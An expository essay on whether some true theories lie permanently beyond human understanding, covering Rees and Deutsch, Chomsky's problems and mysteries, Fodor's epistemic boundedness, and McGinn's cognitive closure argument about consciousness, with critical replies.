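# Cognitive Closure and Universal Explainers: Two Views of the Limits of Human Understanding

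## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether humans can understand everything there is to understand, or whether some true theories are permanently beyond them, as physics is beyond other animals. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then president of the Royal Society, raised the second possibility in an interview for Prospect, *Cosmic man* (2010). He said that just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, there could be aspects of reality "beyond the capacity of our brains". Human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah some 200,000 years ago, and Rees saw no particular reason why they should be able to understand the deepest levels of reality. He thought it remarkable that they had got as far as quantum theory and Einstein's theory of gravity.

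David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, quotes the comparison in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to reject it, because he holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. The wording he quotes is close to that in Oneindia's *Aliens could be among us, says Britain's top astronomer* (2010), where Rees makes the comparison just after suggesting that life and intelligence could exist in forms people cannot conceive. His suggestion adds the possibility that other minds might understand what people miss.

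The first question is whether there are true theories that people could never understand, however long they worked at them. The second is whether a learner far more capable than any person would use concepts that people could never understand. If nothing is beyond human understanding, then the learner's concepts aren't either. But even if some theories are beyond it, any actual learner may not have found them, since a machine might reach superhuman results with ideas that people could learn.

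### How the dispute developed

The worry is much older than Rees. In the late seventeenth century John Locke concluded that people would remain in "incurable ignorance" about matter, and that no science giving true explanations of bodies was within their reach, as Noam Chomsky recounts in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014). Chomsky, a linguist, had revived the idea in 1975 and 1976, when he distinguished questions within a species' cognitive reach, which he called problems, from those outside it, which he called mysteries. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the thesis that something internal to human beings constrains which problems they can solve, and hence what they can know. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn applied Chomsky and Fodor's idea to consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the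 brain explains consciousness but that human minds cannot form a concept of it, a condition he called cognitive closure. In 1991 Owen Flanagan labelled thinkers of this kind "the new mysterians", after a rock group, and mysterianism became the usual name for the view that some questions with natural answers lie permanently beyond human understanding. McGinn's 1993 book extended his diagnosis to other old philosophical problems, among them free will and the self. Deutsch argued the opposite in his 2011 book. Chomsky replied in a 2014 lecture at the Vatican that an endless quest for explanations need not be limitless, just as English is infinite but does not include Greek. Rees and Deutsch have continued to disagree, and Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* gives Deutsch's position as "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery".

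### Concepts, explanations and more capable learners

In this report, a concept is whatever lets a mind pick out a kind of thing and think about it. *Prime number*, *electron* and *debt* are concepts. A creature without the concept of a prime number can still come across seven objects, but it cannot wonder whether seven is prime.

An explanation answers a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as closing a gap between the best current theory and what people observe, so that the observation turns out to be what one should have expected. On their account, a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They also connect explaining with compressing. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce every entry in an endless table of an ideal pendulum's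 positions. But they point out that compression isn't enough for explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it better.

A more capable learner is a system that learns to perform tasks well beyond the level of the best people. In practice this means a neural network, a program with a very large number of values that a training procedure adjusts using data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention networks that play Go and poker at a superhuman level. No one wrote down how these networks should play, and they may well rely on concepts that no one gave them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the concepts available to a machine and those available to a person as overlapping sets. People could learn some of the machine-only concepts through effort and good explanation. Those that people could never learn are called *alien concepts*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi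 leave the existence of important alien concepts as an open conjecture and don't argue either way.

### Four things "understand" can mean

How far human understanding can reach depends largely on what "understanding" means, and the word covers at least four different conditions. A simple theorem is enough to show how they differ. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

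A pupil may believe the theorem because the teacher said it was true and the teacher is usually right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of belief to belief in an oracle. It rests on the speaker's track record, not on the content of what the speaker says. Most people believe most of mathematics in this way, and professional mathematicians could come to do so too if a machine were reliable enough.

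Checking the theorem step by step takes more. It holds for *n* = 1, since 1 is 1². Suppose it holds for some number *k*, so that the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 equals (*k* + 1)². So the theorem also holds for *k* + 1, and repeating this step extends it to every positive whole number. A person or a computer can confirm each line without understanding how odd numbers are connected to squares.

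Another ability is using the theorem on new cases. For example, the sum 51 + 53 + 55 + … + 99 is the sum of the first fifty odd numbers minus the sum of the first twenty-five, or 2,500 − 625 = 1,875. Someone could become very quick at such sums without ever having seen a proof.

Seeing why the theorem holds is different again. Three counters laid in an L around a single counter make a square two counters wide, and five more around that make a square three wide. Extending a square of side *k* in this way takes *k* counters along one edge, *k* along the next and one for the corner, or 2*k* + 1 in all. Odd numbers add up to squares because each odd number is the number of counters in the border that turns one square into the next. The algebra contains this same step, so a person can verify it in symbols and still find the result surprising. It is hard to say what the person with the counters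 has gained, but at least part of it is the ability to apply the insight to other sums. If the pattern starts with two counters in a row instead of one, the same L-shaped borders show that even numbers add up to rectangles one counter longer than they are wide (2 + 4 + 6 is 3 × 4).

A person can meet some of the four conditions without meeting others. People use results that they could not check, and someone may see from the counters why a result holds but be unable to write out the proof. A claim that people can never understand a theory therefore means little unless it is clear which condition they can never meet. Rees suggested in the New Statesman (2010) that computers might make future discoveries by "brute force" rather than insight. People would then have theories that they had good reason to trust, and could perhaps use, without anyone seeing why they held. Similarly, mathematicians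 can have a machine-made proof in which every step has been checked and still not see why the result holds.

### In principle and in practice

McGinn claims that a kind of mind may form concepts in ways that cannot extend to a given theory, so that no amount of extra time would help it understand the theory. By contrast, a billion-page proof in which every page is ordinary mathematics is beyond people only in practice. No one will ever read it through, but a reader who lived long enough and kept good notes would finish it.

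Rees's examples mix the two. He wrote in the New Statesman that the mathematics needed to fully understand space and time could prove "just too hard" for physicists, and that attempts to understand very complex systems, above all the human brain, will reach the limits first. In the later essay that Scientific American quotes, he describes crucial concepts that people are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. A longer life or a faster computer might make the hard mathematics solvable, but it is much less obvious that either would supply a missing concept.

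The optimistic claim also concerns what is possible in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that people have limited memory, speed and attention compared with future machines. The strong form of what they call *explanatory optimism* is that people could nonetheless understand everything important in such a machine's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. The more time the claim allows, the harder it is to refute, but the less we can infer from it about what people will actually come to know. For example, a concept that took ten thousand years to learn would count as understandable, even though nobody would ever learn it.

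It also matters who is supposed to do the understanding. The philosopher Peter Carruthers remarks in *On Fodor's Problem* that there is no reason to think one person's unaided thinking can do what science can do. The claim that a lone mind has limits is therefore much weaker than the claim that a community with libraries, notation and computers has them. Rees intends the stronger claim. The summary of his lecture in University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* refers to concepts that human brains might fail to grasp "even computer-aided". But it is less clear what counts as success for a community than for a person. If fifty specialists each check a fiftieth of a proof, the community has checked the whole proof, though no member has. This hardly matters for trusting and using the result, but it is much more doubtful whether a community can see why something holds when none of its members does.

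Finally, when nobody yet understands a theory, people cannot tell from that failure alone whether they ever could. Chomsky gives an example from chemistry. Bertrand Russell observed in 1927 that physics could not at present account for the laws of chemistry. He was right, and the gap was deeper than he thought, because chemistry could never be reduced to the physics of his day. A new physics, quantum theory, closed the gap by unifying with a chemistry that had hardly changed. Someone in 1920 who took the long failure to show a permanent human limit would have been mistaken. McGinn accepts that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and he rests his case on further arguments.

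The feeling of mystery is also an unreliable guide to the limits of human understanding. McGinn describes a mind that can sense a problem but can never form the ideas needed to solve it, and so remains perplexed. A chimpanzee, however, is not perplexed by quantum theory. If some part of reality is beyond human understanding in the way that physics is beyond a chimpanzee's, people may not realize that anything is missing.

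### Species and explanations

Chomsky and McGinn start from kinds of organism. Chomsky says that something should be called a mystery only relative to an organism, because a mystery for rats might not be one for humans, and what is a mystery for humans is instinctive for ants and bees. McGinn likewise defines closure for a type of mind. Deutsch starts from explanations and how far they reach, and asks what a being must be able to do to create and understand them. Because their starting points differ, the two sides may sometimes contradict each other in words while agreeing about the facts.

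This seems to happen with gravity. In Newton's theory, bodies attract each other across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. On Chomsky's reading of the history, physicists never made that attraction conceivable. They gave up asking for a conceivable world and settled for intelligible theories. Chomsky therefore treats Locke's pessimism about matter as well founded, while McGinn writes that it looks today as if Locke was wrong. The two are on the same side of the main dispute and neither doubts Newton's theory, but they disagree about whether people understand the physical world. The answer depends on whether understanding requires only a good theory or also a world that makes intuitive sense. Deutsch, who asks only for explanations, could accept much of what Chomsky says about gravity without giving up any of his own claims.

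Part of the dispute remains, because McGinn's definition of closure covers theories as well as properties. He holds that there is a true theory of how the brain gives rise to consciousness, but that human beings cannot come to understand it. Deutsch holds that if there is such an explanation, people can understand it.

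## Chomsky and Fodor: why any mind with a structure has limits

The modern case for limits starts from Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries. His definition of a mystery changed over the years, and the later definition makes a much stronger claim.

### Two meanings of "mystery"

In his 1976 essay on the study of language, Chomsky divided questions into problems and mysteries, according to how much progress people had made on them. Problems seemed to be within reach of methods and concepts that researchers already understood moderately well, while mysteries remained as obscure as when they were first asked. He admitted that the division was partly personal judgement, since other people saw mysteries where he saw clear issues, and vice versa.

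His own field has examples of both. Linguists have learned a great deal about the rules people use to build sentences, as Chomsky (2017) recounts in *The Galilean Challenge*. But speakers also choose what to say in ways that fit the situation without being forced by it. Nobody can explain how they do this, and Chomsky still calls it a mystery.

By 2014 Chomsky was using "mystery" for questions outside the capacity of a species. This definition and the older one classify a question differently once someone answers it. The link between chemistry and physics, for example, would count as a mystery on the older definition until quantum theory supplied it, but on the newer definition it was never a mystery for humans. Anyone who knows the field can apply the older definition, because it describes the state of research. Calling a question a mystery in the newer sense is a prediction about all future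 research, so it needs an argument that doesn't rest only on past failures.

Chomsky doesn't present this as a change of mind. In the interview *Idan Landau and Noam Chomsky on Skepticism* (2020), Landau, a linguist, suggested that Chomsky had become more sceptical in his later work. Chomsky replied that his interest in the distinction, in its organism-relative sense, went back to the 1976 essay and to private conversations before it. He may well have had both ideas all along. But only the newer definition conflicts with Deutsch's view, since Deutsch can agree that many questions are still obscure.

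### From scope to limits

Chomsky's argument that there are mysteries in the newer sense is short:

1. An organism's genetic endowment lets it grow in some ways and, by the same fact, excludes others. What enables people to grow arms, legs and a mammalian visual system prevents them from growing wings and an insect's visual system.
2. Human beings are organisms, and their cognitive capacities are as much a part of their biology as their limbs.
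3. So the endowment that enables people to think in some ways prevents them from thinking in others. Cognitive scope brings cognitive limits.

Chomsky says that the "new mysterianism" should be called "truism", because he thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology has already accepted the premises. In his view, people resist the conclusion only because they treat the mind differently from the rest of the body. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, an extract from a book of conversations, he asks more bluntly whether "we are some kind of angels". In *What Can We Understand?*, Chomsky (2014) compares the brain with the "gut brain", the network of nerve cells in the digestive system. The small intestine alone has about 100 million of these cells, and the network can control reflexes without any input from the brain or spinal cord. Everyone agrees that its inborn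 structure determines what it can and cannot do, and Chomsky sees no reason to study the brain in the head on different principles.

He also thinks people should be grateful for their limits. If genes put no constraints on growth, an organism would become a shapeless creature that reflected the accidents of its surroundings. Similarly, he thinks a mind without constraints would have no scope.

The comparison with bodies is weaker than it looks. A forelimb can't easily be both a good arm and a good wing, so growing an arm gets in the way of growing a wing. Concepts don't obviously compete like this. Learning what a prime number is, for example, doesn't make someone less able to learn what a debt is.

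Learning gives us a better reason to think that a mind needs constraints. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 8 expect 16 next. But the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and gives 14 for *n* = 4. Infinitely many other formulas fit the same three numbers. A learner who treated them all alike would have no reason to expect one continuation over another. Any mind that learns from limited evidence must therefore favour some hypotheses before the evidence rules out the others.

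Chomsky calls the innate abilities that people use to do science the *science-forming capacity*. These abilities let people construct theories from scattered evidence, and they also restrict which theories people can construct. People may find the answer to a question if the true theory is one they can construct; otherwise, the question is a mystery for humans.

But a mind can favour some hypotheses without excluding the others. If the fourth number turns out to be 14, people give up on doubling and look for another formula. Such a bias can delay a discovery, but it needn't prevent it. Chomsky needs the stronger claim that some true theories are outside the range of hypotheses the mind can form, and the need for constraints on learning doesn't establish that.

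The philosopher John Collins (2002), in *On the very idea of a science forming faculty*, looked for other support for such a faculty and found it inadequate. He accepts that people can coherently call particular questions problems or mysteries, but he denies that an innate faculty best explains the evidence for even a loose general division between the two. Questions can also stay open because people lack the data, and Chomsky himself gives two examples. He agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin that people will learn almost nothing about how human cognition evolved, because the evidence isn't available. He also points out that much of what scientists know about vision comes from invasive experiments on cats and monkeys. Language can't be studied this way, because no other animal has it and ethics forbids such experiments on people. In both cases the answer could be well within human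 understanding. A long list of unanswered questions is therefore poor evidence of a cognitive limit unless it leaves out those that are open only for lack of data.

### What science gave up after Newton

Chomsky thinks the history of physics provides a plausible example of a limit. Seventeenth-century scientists held what they called the mechanical philosophy, which said that the world was a machine whose parts moved each other by direct contact, like gears and levers. Galileo considered a theory intelligible only if people could build a device that duplicated what it described. Descartes, Leibniz and Newton accepted this standard of intelligibility.

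Gravity failed the mechanical standard because it acts across empty space, where there is nothing to push or pull. Newton and Leibniz both found this inconceivable. Leibniz dismissed the attraction as an unreasonable "occult" property. Newton answered that only the causes of his principles were occult, not the principles themselves, and he hoped that someone would eventually explain those causes in something like mechanical terms. Nobody did, and later physicists got used to the attraction and stopped asking for a mechanism. On Chomsky's reading, they tacitly lowered the goal of science from making the world conceivable to finding intelligible theories of it.

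David Hume wrote that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to "that obscurity, in which they ever did and ever will remain". Chomsky (2009) took the title of *The Mysteries of Nature* from this passage and told Moro that, as far as anyone knows, Hume was right.

In Einstein's general theory of relativity, matter curves space and time, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light. Bodies no longer act on each other instantly across a distance, so physicists did eventually remove the feature that Newton found absurd. But they didn't find a mechanical explanation of gravity, and curved space-time is at least as hard to picture as attraction through a void. Chomsky can therefore treat Einstein's theory as another intelligible theory of an inconceivable world.

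*Representational access* to some part of the world means being able to develop an accurate theory of it, whether or not the theory makes intuitive sense. *Imaginative understanding* is immediate, intuitive comprehension of what a theory says. Newton had representational access to gravity. He could calculate a planet's orbit, check the calculation, and see why his law gave the orbit its shape. But he lacked imaginative understanding of how one body could pull another without touching it. When Chomsky says that people don't understand the material world, he means that they lack imaginative understanding of it.

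Chomsky suggests that people can think of an event only as determined or random, and that free human action might be neither. He adds that such a cognitive limit "would not preclude an intelligible theory" of free action, although science is nowhere near having one.

His two arguments therefore concern different limits. A rat that never learns to run a maze based on prime numbers lacks the concept, and so it lacks representational access. Physicists after Newton had an accurate theory that they couldn't picture. Deutsch denies that people are ever in the rat's position, and the physicists' case doesn't show that they are. If anything, it helps Deutsch a little, because it shows that people can find accurate theories of things they cannot imagine.

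### Fodor's more general argument

Fodor argues that any mind must have some structure of its own, and that this structure fixes which concepts it can have. A mind can only consider hypotheses it can express in its concepts. If a true hypothesis needs some other concept, the mind can't believe, test or even reject it. This reasoning doesn't depend on genes or on the history of physics, and it would apply to a machine or a Martian as much as to a person.

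*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) is best known for the idea that some mental systems, such as those for perceiving and analysing sentences, are specialised modules. Fodor treated the question of limits separately. By his reasoning, even a mind made up of a single general-purpose system would have limits, because it would still have a structure.

Structure can limit a mind in several ways. Fodor distinguishes the information a mind starts with, such as the facts about possible languages that Chomsky thinks infants are born knowing, from mechanisms such as memory. He mentions the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat only about seven unrelated items after hearing them once. It is as if the head contained a box that holds about seven things, rather than as if people were born believing a rule that tells them to forget the eighth. Writing things down gets around this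 kind of limit, but it is less obvious that it could supply a missing concept.

Fodor discussed limits that come from missing concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds three more kinds, which it calls syntactic, abductive and implementational. A mind with a syntactic limit might have all the right concepts but no way of combining them into the right hypothesis. One with an abductive limit might be able to state the hypothesis but never think of it as an explanation. One with an implementational limit might run out of memory before it had worked out what followed from the hypothesis. This last limit is a practical one, and people might get round an abductive limit if somebody else suggested the hypothesis to them.

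It is hard to deny that minds have structure, but the argument doesn't show how much any particular structure excludes. Decimal notation has a very simple structure, ten digits and a rule about their places, yet it can express every whole number. It can't express the square root of 2 exactly in finitely many digits, but people solved this by adding the symbol √. So knowing that a system has a structure isn't enough to tell whether it leaves out anything important, or whether its users can extend it. Fodor could reply that a mind's ability to extend its notation also depends on its structure. That is true, but it doesn't identify a concept that people can never acquire.

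People also pick up concepts by relying on others. Someone who has read one newspaper article about quarks can ask questions about them and leave it to physicists to say exactly what they are. If this counts as having the concept, a person's own mental structure restricts their concepts much less than Fodor supposed. But having the concept in this way isn't enough to understand the physics.

### Two inferences from evolution

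People have drawn opposite conclusions from evolution about how far human understanding reaches. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his book *How the Mind Works* (1997), gave Chomsky's argument an evolutionary form. In *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable*, Stevan Harnad lists him among those who repeated the argument. Pinker argued that natural selection shaped human minds to solve our ancestors' life-and-death problems, not to answer every question people can ask. On this view, consciousness and free will may baffle people because they don't suit the kind of thinking that selection produced.

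The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, by contrast, argued that it is not very surprising that people find nature intelligible, because human minds developed within nature and people survived by learning about it.

Rescher's inference works best for things that people's ancestors had to deal with, such as animals, weather and stone tools. Knowing about electrons wouldn't have helped anyone survive in the Stone Age. But electrons are a problem for Pinker's inference too. Chomsky reports that the human capacity for language hasn't detectably evolved since people left Africa, perhaps 50,000 to 80,000 years ago, and he thinks the same is probably true of cognitive capacity in general. If so, minds much like those of Stone Age hunters discovered quantum theory, even though selection can't have prepared them for it. A subject's distance from the problems of ancestral life is therefore a poor guide to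 whether people can understand it.

### Infinite is not limitless

In his 2014 reply to Deutsch, Chomsky relies partly on a summary of Deutsch's thesis by the philosopher and physicist David Albert. In this summary, a community that has learned to invent and evaluate hypotheses has capacities that are "literally, mathematically, infinite" in the long run. Chomsky answers that infinite doesn't mean limitless. For example, English has no longest sentence but doesn't include Greek, and the integers are infinite but don't include real numbers such as √2 and π.

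This is right as a point of logic. People might go on finding better explanations forever and still never reach some of them, just as someone who counted forever would never reach √2. So even if progress has no end, it doesn't follow that people can understand everything. But Chomsky's examples don't show that there are any explanations people can't reach.

The analogy with Greek is imperfect because English speakers can learn Greek. They can also translate most of what a Greek says, so even those who never learn the language can understand most of the thoughts its sentences express. In Chomsky's own theory, both languages come from a language faculty that all people share. A closer analogy would be a language that no human could learn.

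He describes something like this in *The Galilean Challenge*. In the sentence "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", the first word goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. Listeners go by how the words group into phrases, not by how close together they are. Chomsky holds that the rules of every human language work this way. Andrea Moro initiated research in Milan that tested people on invented languages. The language areas of their brains showed normal activity when a language followed this principle, but the activity was diffuse when its rules depended on word order instead. Chomsky takes this to mean that people were treating the second kind of language as a puzzle. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli also found that ordinary people could work out rules of the second kind if the researchers presented the task as a puzzle, but not if they presented it as a language.

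This comes closer to what Chomsky needs, because it suggests that people cannot learn certain simple rules in the way they learn a language. But the same people worked out the rules by other means, so the limit applied to one faculty rather than to the whole person. Chomsky can reply that whatever people use to solve puzzles must also have a structure, and therefore limits. He may be right, but the experiments give no example of a puzzle beyond those limits.

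The example of the real numbers does involve something impossible, because no language with a finite alphabet can name them all. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list, even an endless one, contains every real number. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can write a new decimal, using only 4s and 5s, whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list. We can list all the expressions of a language with a finite alphabet, starting with the shortest, so we can also list all the real numbers that it can name. By Cantor's proof, that list leaves out some real numbers.

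This limit is permanent, but it would apply to any being that thinks and writes in finite strings of symbols, so it doesn't give other minds an advantage over human ones. It also doesn't put any explanation out of reach, because an explanation that one being can write down for another is a finite string of symbols, and the explanations a language can express can therefore be listed, as the integers can. People also understand why the unnamed numbers exist, since Cantor's proof is only a few lines long.

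### Where the limits fall

If Chomsky's main argument succeeds, it establishes that human thinking has some limits, but not where they are. They might exclude a theory that physics will one day need, or only some ways of thinking that nobody will need. Chomsky notes, for example, that people can't navigate as ants and bees do, but can sometimes match their feats by using sophisticated instruments. A limit on the unaided mind therefore need not limit what people can achieve.

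Chomsky doesn't claim to know where the boundary is. He wants scientists to investigate it by working out the innate parts of perception, reasoning and theory construction, and by testing what people find conceivable. For example, experiments might show whether the mechanical philosophy is close to how people naturally think about the physical world. He told Landau that people should push against their limits while trying to discover them, and that the limits may apply to the questions people can formulate as well as to their ability to answer them.

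Harnad, a cognitive scientist, doubts that any such boundary exists. If people can ask a question in ordinary language, he argues, they should also be able to express and understand its answer, given enough time and luck. Some truths will escape people because they run out of time. Others, such as the statements Kurt Gödel showed to be unprovable, are out of reach for formal reasons. Harnad attributes neither case to a mysterious limitation of the human mind, and he asks what a truth beyond the mind's grasp could be.

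Harnad moves too quickly from expressing an answer to understanding it. People could ask why iron rusts long before anyone had the concept of oxygen, which the answer requires. English could express the answer once chemists had added a word for oxygen, but readers still had to learn what the word meant. Harnad assumes that people can always learn what new words mean, which is what Chomsky disputes. Harnad is more justified in asking for an example. Chomsky suggests several possible mysteries, including free action and the experience of seeing red, but says only that they may be permanent. McGinn went further and tried to show that people cannot reach the answer in the case of consciousness.

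## McGinn: cognitive closure and the mind-body problem

Conscious experience depends on the brain, but nobody can explain how billions of cells, none of which feels anything, together produce the experience of seeing yellow or being in pain. This is the mind-body problem, McGinn's main example of cognitive closure.

The idea that people can't solve the mind-body problem predates McGinn. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, traces it to the physicist John Tyndall, who said in 1868 that people lack the mental organ they would need to reason from a process in the brain to the corresponding thought. McGinn added a definition of this kind of limit and an argument that people are subject to it.

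### What closure means

A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot reach a grasp of it.

Closure applies to kinds of mind rather than to individuals. Someone who never learned calculus isn't closed to it, because other people with the same kind of mind have learned it. But a monkey is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, since no monkey could form the concept.

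The definition mentions both properties and theories because a mind closed to a property can also be closed to a theory that involves it. For example, if understanding a theory requires the concept of an electron, a mind that can't form that concept can't understand the theory. Ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it, and McGinn thinks properties that nobody will ever be able to think about can be just as real.

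A mind's concept-forming procedures are its ways of getting new concepts. For example, people get the concept of yellow by seeing yellow things. A mind is closed to a property only if none of its procedures would ever lead to a concept of it, however long the mind used them. A limit that comes only from the mind's location doesn't count as closure. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but any other mind in our position would have the same difficulty, as Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*.

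Closure is *relative* if some other possible kind of mind could solve the problem, and *absolute* if no possible mind could. Armadillos can't do arithmetic but people can, so arithmetic is only relatively closed. McGinn thinks most cases of closure are relative.

### A mind that can ask but not answer

Harnad argued that people who can ask a question should also be able to understand its answer, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have made similar objections to mysterianism. McGinn describes an imaginary mind, which he calls a *Humean mind*, that can ask questions whose answers it can't understand. The name comes from David Hume's theory that every idea is a copy of something a person has perceived or felt. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, though perhaps dogs and monkeys have minds like this.

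A Humean mind can't form a concept of anything it can't perceive, so it can't think about atoms or molecules. But it can notice that a gas in a sealed container pushes harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and it can wonder whether this has to happen. It does, because the gas consists of molecules, which move faster when the gas is hotter and hit the walls harder and more often. A Humean mind could therefore ask this question but never answer it.

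McGinn builds the limit into the example, so it shows only that a mind could have such a limit, not that ours does. Unlike a Humean mind, people can suppose there are things they can't perceive, and this one extra ability let them develop atomic physics. McGinn argues that understanding consciousness would require yet another ability, which people don't have.

### Why no route leads to P

McGinn first argues that if brains cause consciousness, they must do so because of some natural property, which he calls P. He rejects the views that consciousness doesn't exist, that it needs God or an immaterial soul, and that its link with the brain is a basic fact with no explanation. He compares consciousness with life. We can be confident that some natural process produced life from lifeless matter, whether or not anyone knows what that process is. He thinks the true theory of P would make the link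 between brain and experience seem no stranger than the link between the liver and bile.

People can't find P by introspection, that is, by attending to their own experiences. Someone with a headache is aware of the pain but not of how it depends on nerve cells, and attending to the pain more closely doesn't help. Analysing the concept of pain doesn't help either, just as nobody could have discovered how living things work by thinking about the concept of life.

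McGinn argues that people could not find P by observing the brain either. The senses present things as laid out in space, with shapes, sizes and positions. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would make it clear why the brain was conscious. He expects them to fail, as they would if they tried to imagine seeing something in a rock that showed it was conscious. He concludes that no spatial property could explain consciousness, and therefore that nobody could perceive P.

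McGinn argues that people can't infer P from observations of the brain, even though physicists inferred that electrons exist without seeing them. He says such inferences follow a "principle of homogeneity", under which a concept introduced to explain observations is of the same general kind as the observations. For example, people formed the concept of a molecule by thinking of ordinary objects and imagining much smaller ones. Observations of the brain concern physical events, and McGinn holds that every physical event has a purely physical explanation. Scientists therefore don't need consciousness to explain what they observe in the brain, so they don't need the property that explains consciousness either. If introspection, perception and inference all fail, people have no way to form the concept of P.

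### The argument about bats

McGinn has a separate argument about the experiences of other animals. Bats find their way by listening to echoes of their own calls. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that people can't form a concept of what this is like for a bat, just as someone born blind can't form a concept of what it is like to see red. He then reasons as follows:

1. A general theory of how brains produce experiences would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences.
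2. Nobody could understand that explanation without a concept of those experiences.
3. People can't form that concept.
4. So people can't understand the general theory.

This argument doesn't rule out a theory of how human brains produce human experiences. To rule one out, McGinn needs the argument about introspection, perception and inference.

Arias Domínguez objects that McGinn uses P sometimes for the general property that makes any brain conscious and sometimes for the particular brain state behind a particular experience. Perhaps people could understand the general property without having a concept of every experience it produces. Biologists, for example, understand how genes specify proteins without knowing every protein. This shows that understanding a general mechanism needn't require knowing all its products, although the comparison is imperfect because a biologist could study any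 protein, while nobody could acquire the bat's experience.

### Why more intelligence would not help

In a footnote, McGinn adds that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't remove the limit. Our descendants will still fail to solve the mind-body problem, however big their frontal lobes become, if they continue to base their concepts of the world on perception and introspection. Thinking faster and remembering more wouldn't help them, because they would still be using procedures that don't lead to P.

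McGinn suspects that the true theory of consciousness is fairly simple. Consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution and is widespread among animals. Language is more advanced, yet people have made some progress in explaining it. He concludes that the mind-body problem is hard because of the kind of problem it is rather than how complex it is.

A mind that could solve the mind-body problem would need a different way of forming concepts. McGinn's model is mathematics, since the concept of a number doesn't seem to come from perception or introspection. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers might find the problem easy, and the closure would then be only relative. If no such mind is possible, the closure is absolute. McGinn leaves the question open, though he says absolute closure wouldn't surprise him.

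If McGinn is right, a machine could far outperform people while using only the kinds of concepts they already have, and a machine no more intelligent than a person might form concepts that people can't. In his 1993 book, he also allowed that a question might be beyond a mind simply because it is too complex, a limit that a larger mind could presumably overcome.

### Extending the idea to other questions

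In 1989 McGinn thought that the concept of free will was incoherent, and that it was therefore reasonable to deny that free will exists. He didn't think that it had a hidden explanation. He later changed his mind, and in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) he proposed that free will, the self, meaning and knowledge might all be natural phenomena that people are unable to explain. He called this view transcendental naturalism.

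McGinn thinks philosophers move between the same four responses to such questions. In the case of consciousness, some say that an experience is just a brain state. Others accept the link between brain and experience as a basic fact, appeal to something supernatural, or deny that consciousness exists. McGinn finds all four unsatisfactory and offers closure as an alternative. But Pérez (2005) points out in *Mysteries and Scandals* that the failure of philosophers' answers so far doesn't prove that people can't find one that works.

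McGinn conjectures that people might be closed to the answers because they make sense of things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. He calls this way of thinking *Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings*, or CALM. Physicists explain an object by its particles and the forces between them, and linguists explain a sentence by its words and the rules for combining them. But a conscious experience doesn't seem to consist of brain cells in the way a sentence consists of words. Someone could know every cell and connection in a brain and still not see why it had experiences.

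McGinn imagines creatures who understand gaps between solid objects but can't conceive of gaps inside them, to show how a simple fact could look like a deep puzzle. When these creatures compress something, they can't explain how it comes to take up less space. We would tell them that its atoms move closer together, but they can't form the idea of empty space between atoms. They might decide that compression is a miracle, or that it never really happens.

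McGinn distinguishes closure from *bias*. A mind with a bias finds a subject difficult but may master it by using another ability. In Smith and Tsimpli's experiments, for example, people who couldn't learn certain rules as a language worked them out as a puzzle. A bias amounts to closure only if none of the mind's other abilities can compensate for it. McGinn leans towards closure for philosophy, but Pérez argues that he hasn't shown that CALM is the only way people can think, since they may use it in physics and linguistics and think in other ways about other subjects.

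She also accuses him of contradicting himself. He says that nothing is special about consciousness or free will, but then explains why they resist CALM by saying what kinds of things they are. McGinn could answer that a subject can be ordinary in itself and still not suit a human method. Compression, for example, is an ordinary process, but it is mysterious to the creatures who can't imagine gaps.

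A more serious problem for CALM appears in one of McGinn's own footnotes. He accepts that parts of quantum physics don't fit CALM, and he suggests that Newton's gravity seemed mysterious for the same reason. Yet people discovered both theories and use them to make accurate predictions. So a subject's failure to fit CALM needn't prevent people from discovering the true theory, though it may keep the theory from seeming intuitive.

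### Can people form concepts of a new kind?

McGinn's 1989 argument depends heavily on the principle of homogeneity. Pérez replies that physicists and chemists didn't form concepts such as energy, spin and valence by analogy with things in space. Spin is a doubtful example, because physicists first pictured the electron as a tiny rotating ball. But they kept the concept after they had to give up that picture, so people can keep a concept even after dropping the familiar analogy it began with.

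Arias Domínguez gives a better example. Einstein took the concept of curved space-time from an abstract branch of geometry, not from anything he had perceived. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. People therefore have another source of concepts, and they have used it to explain the physical world.

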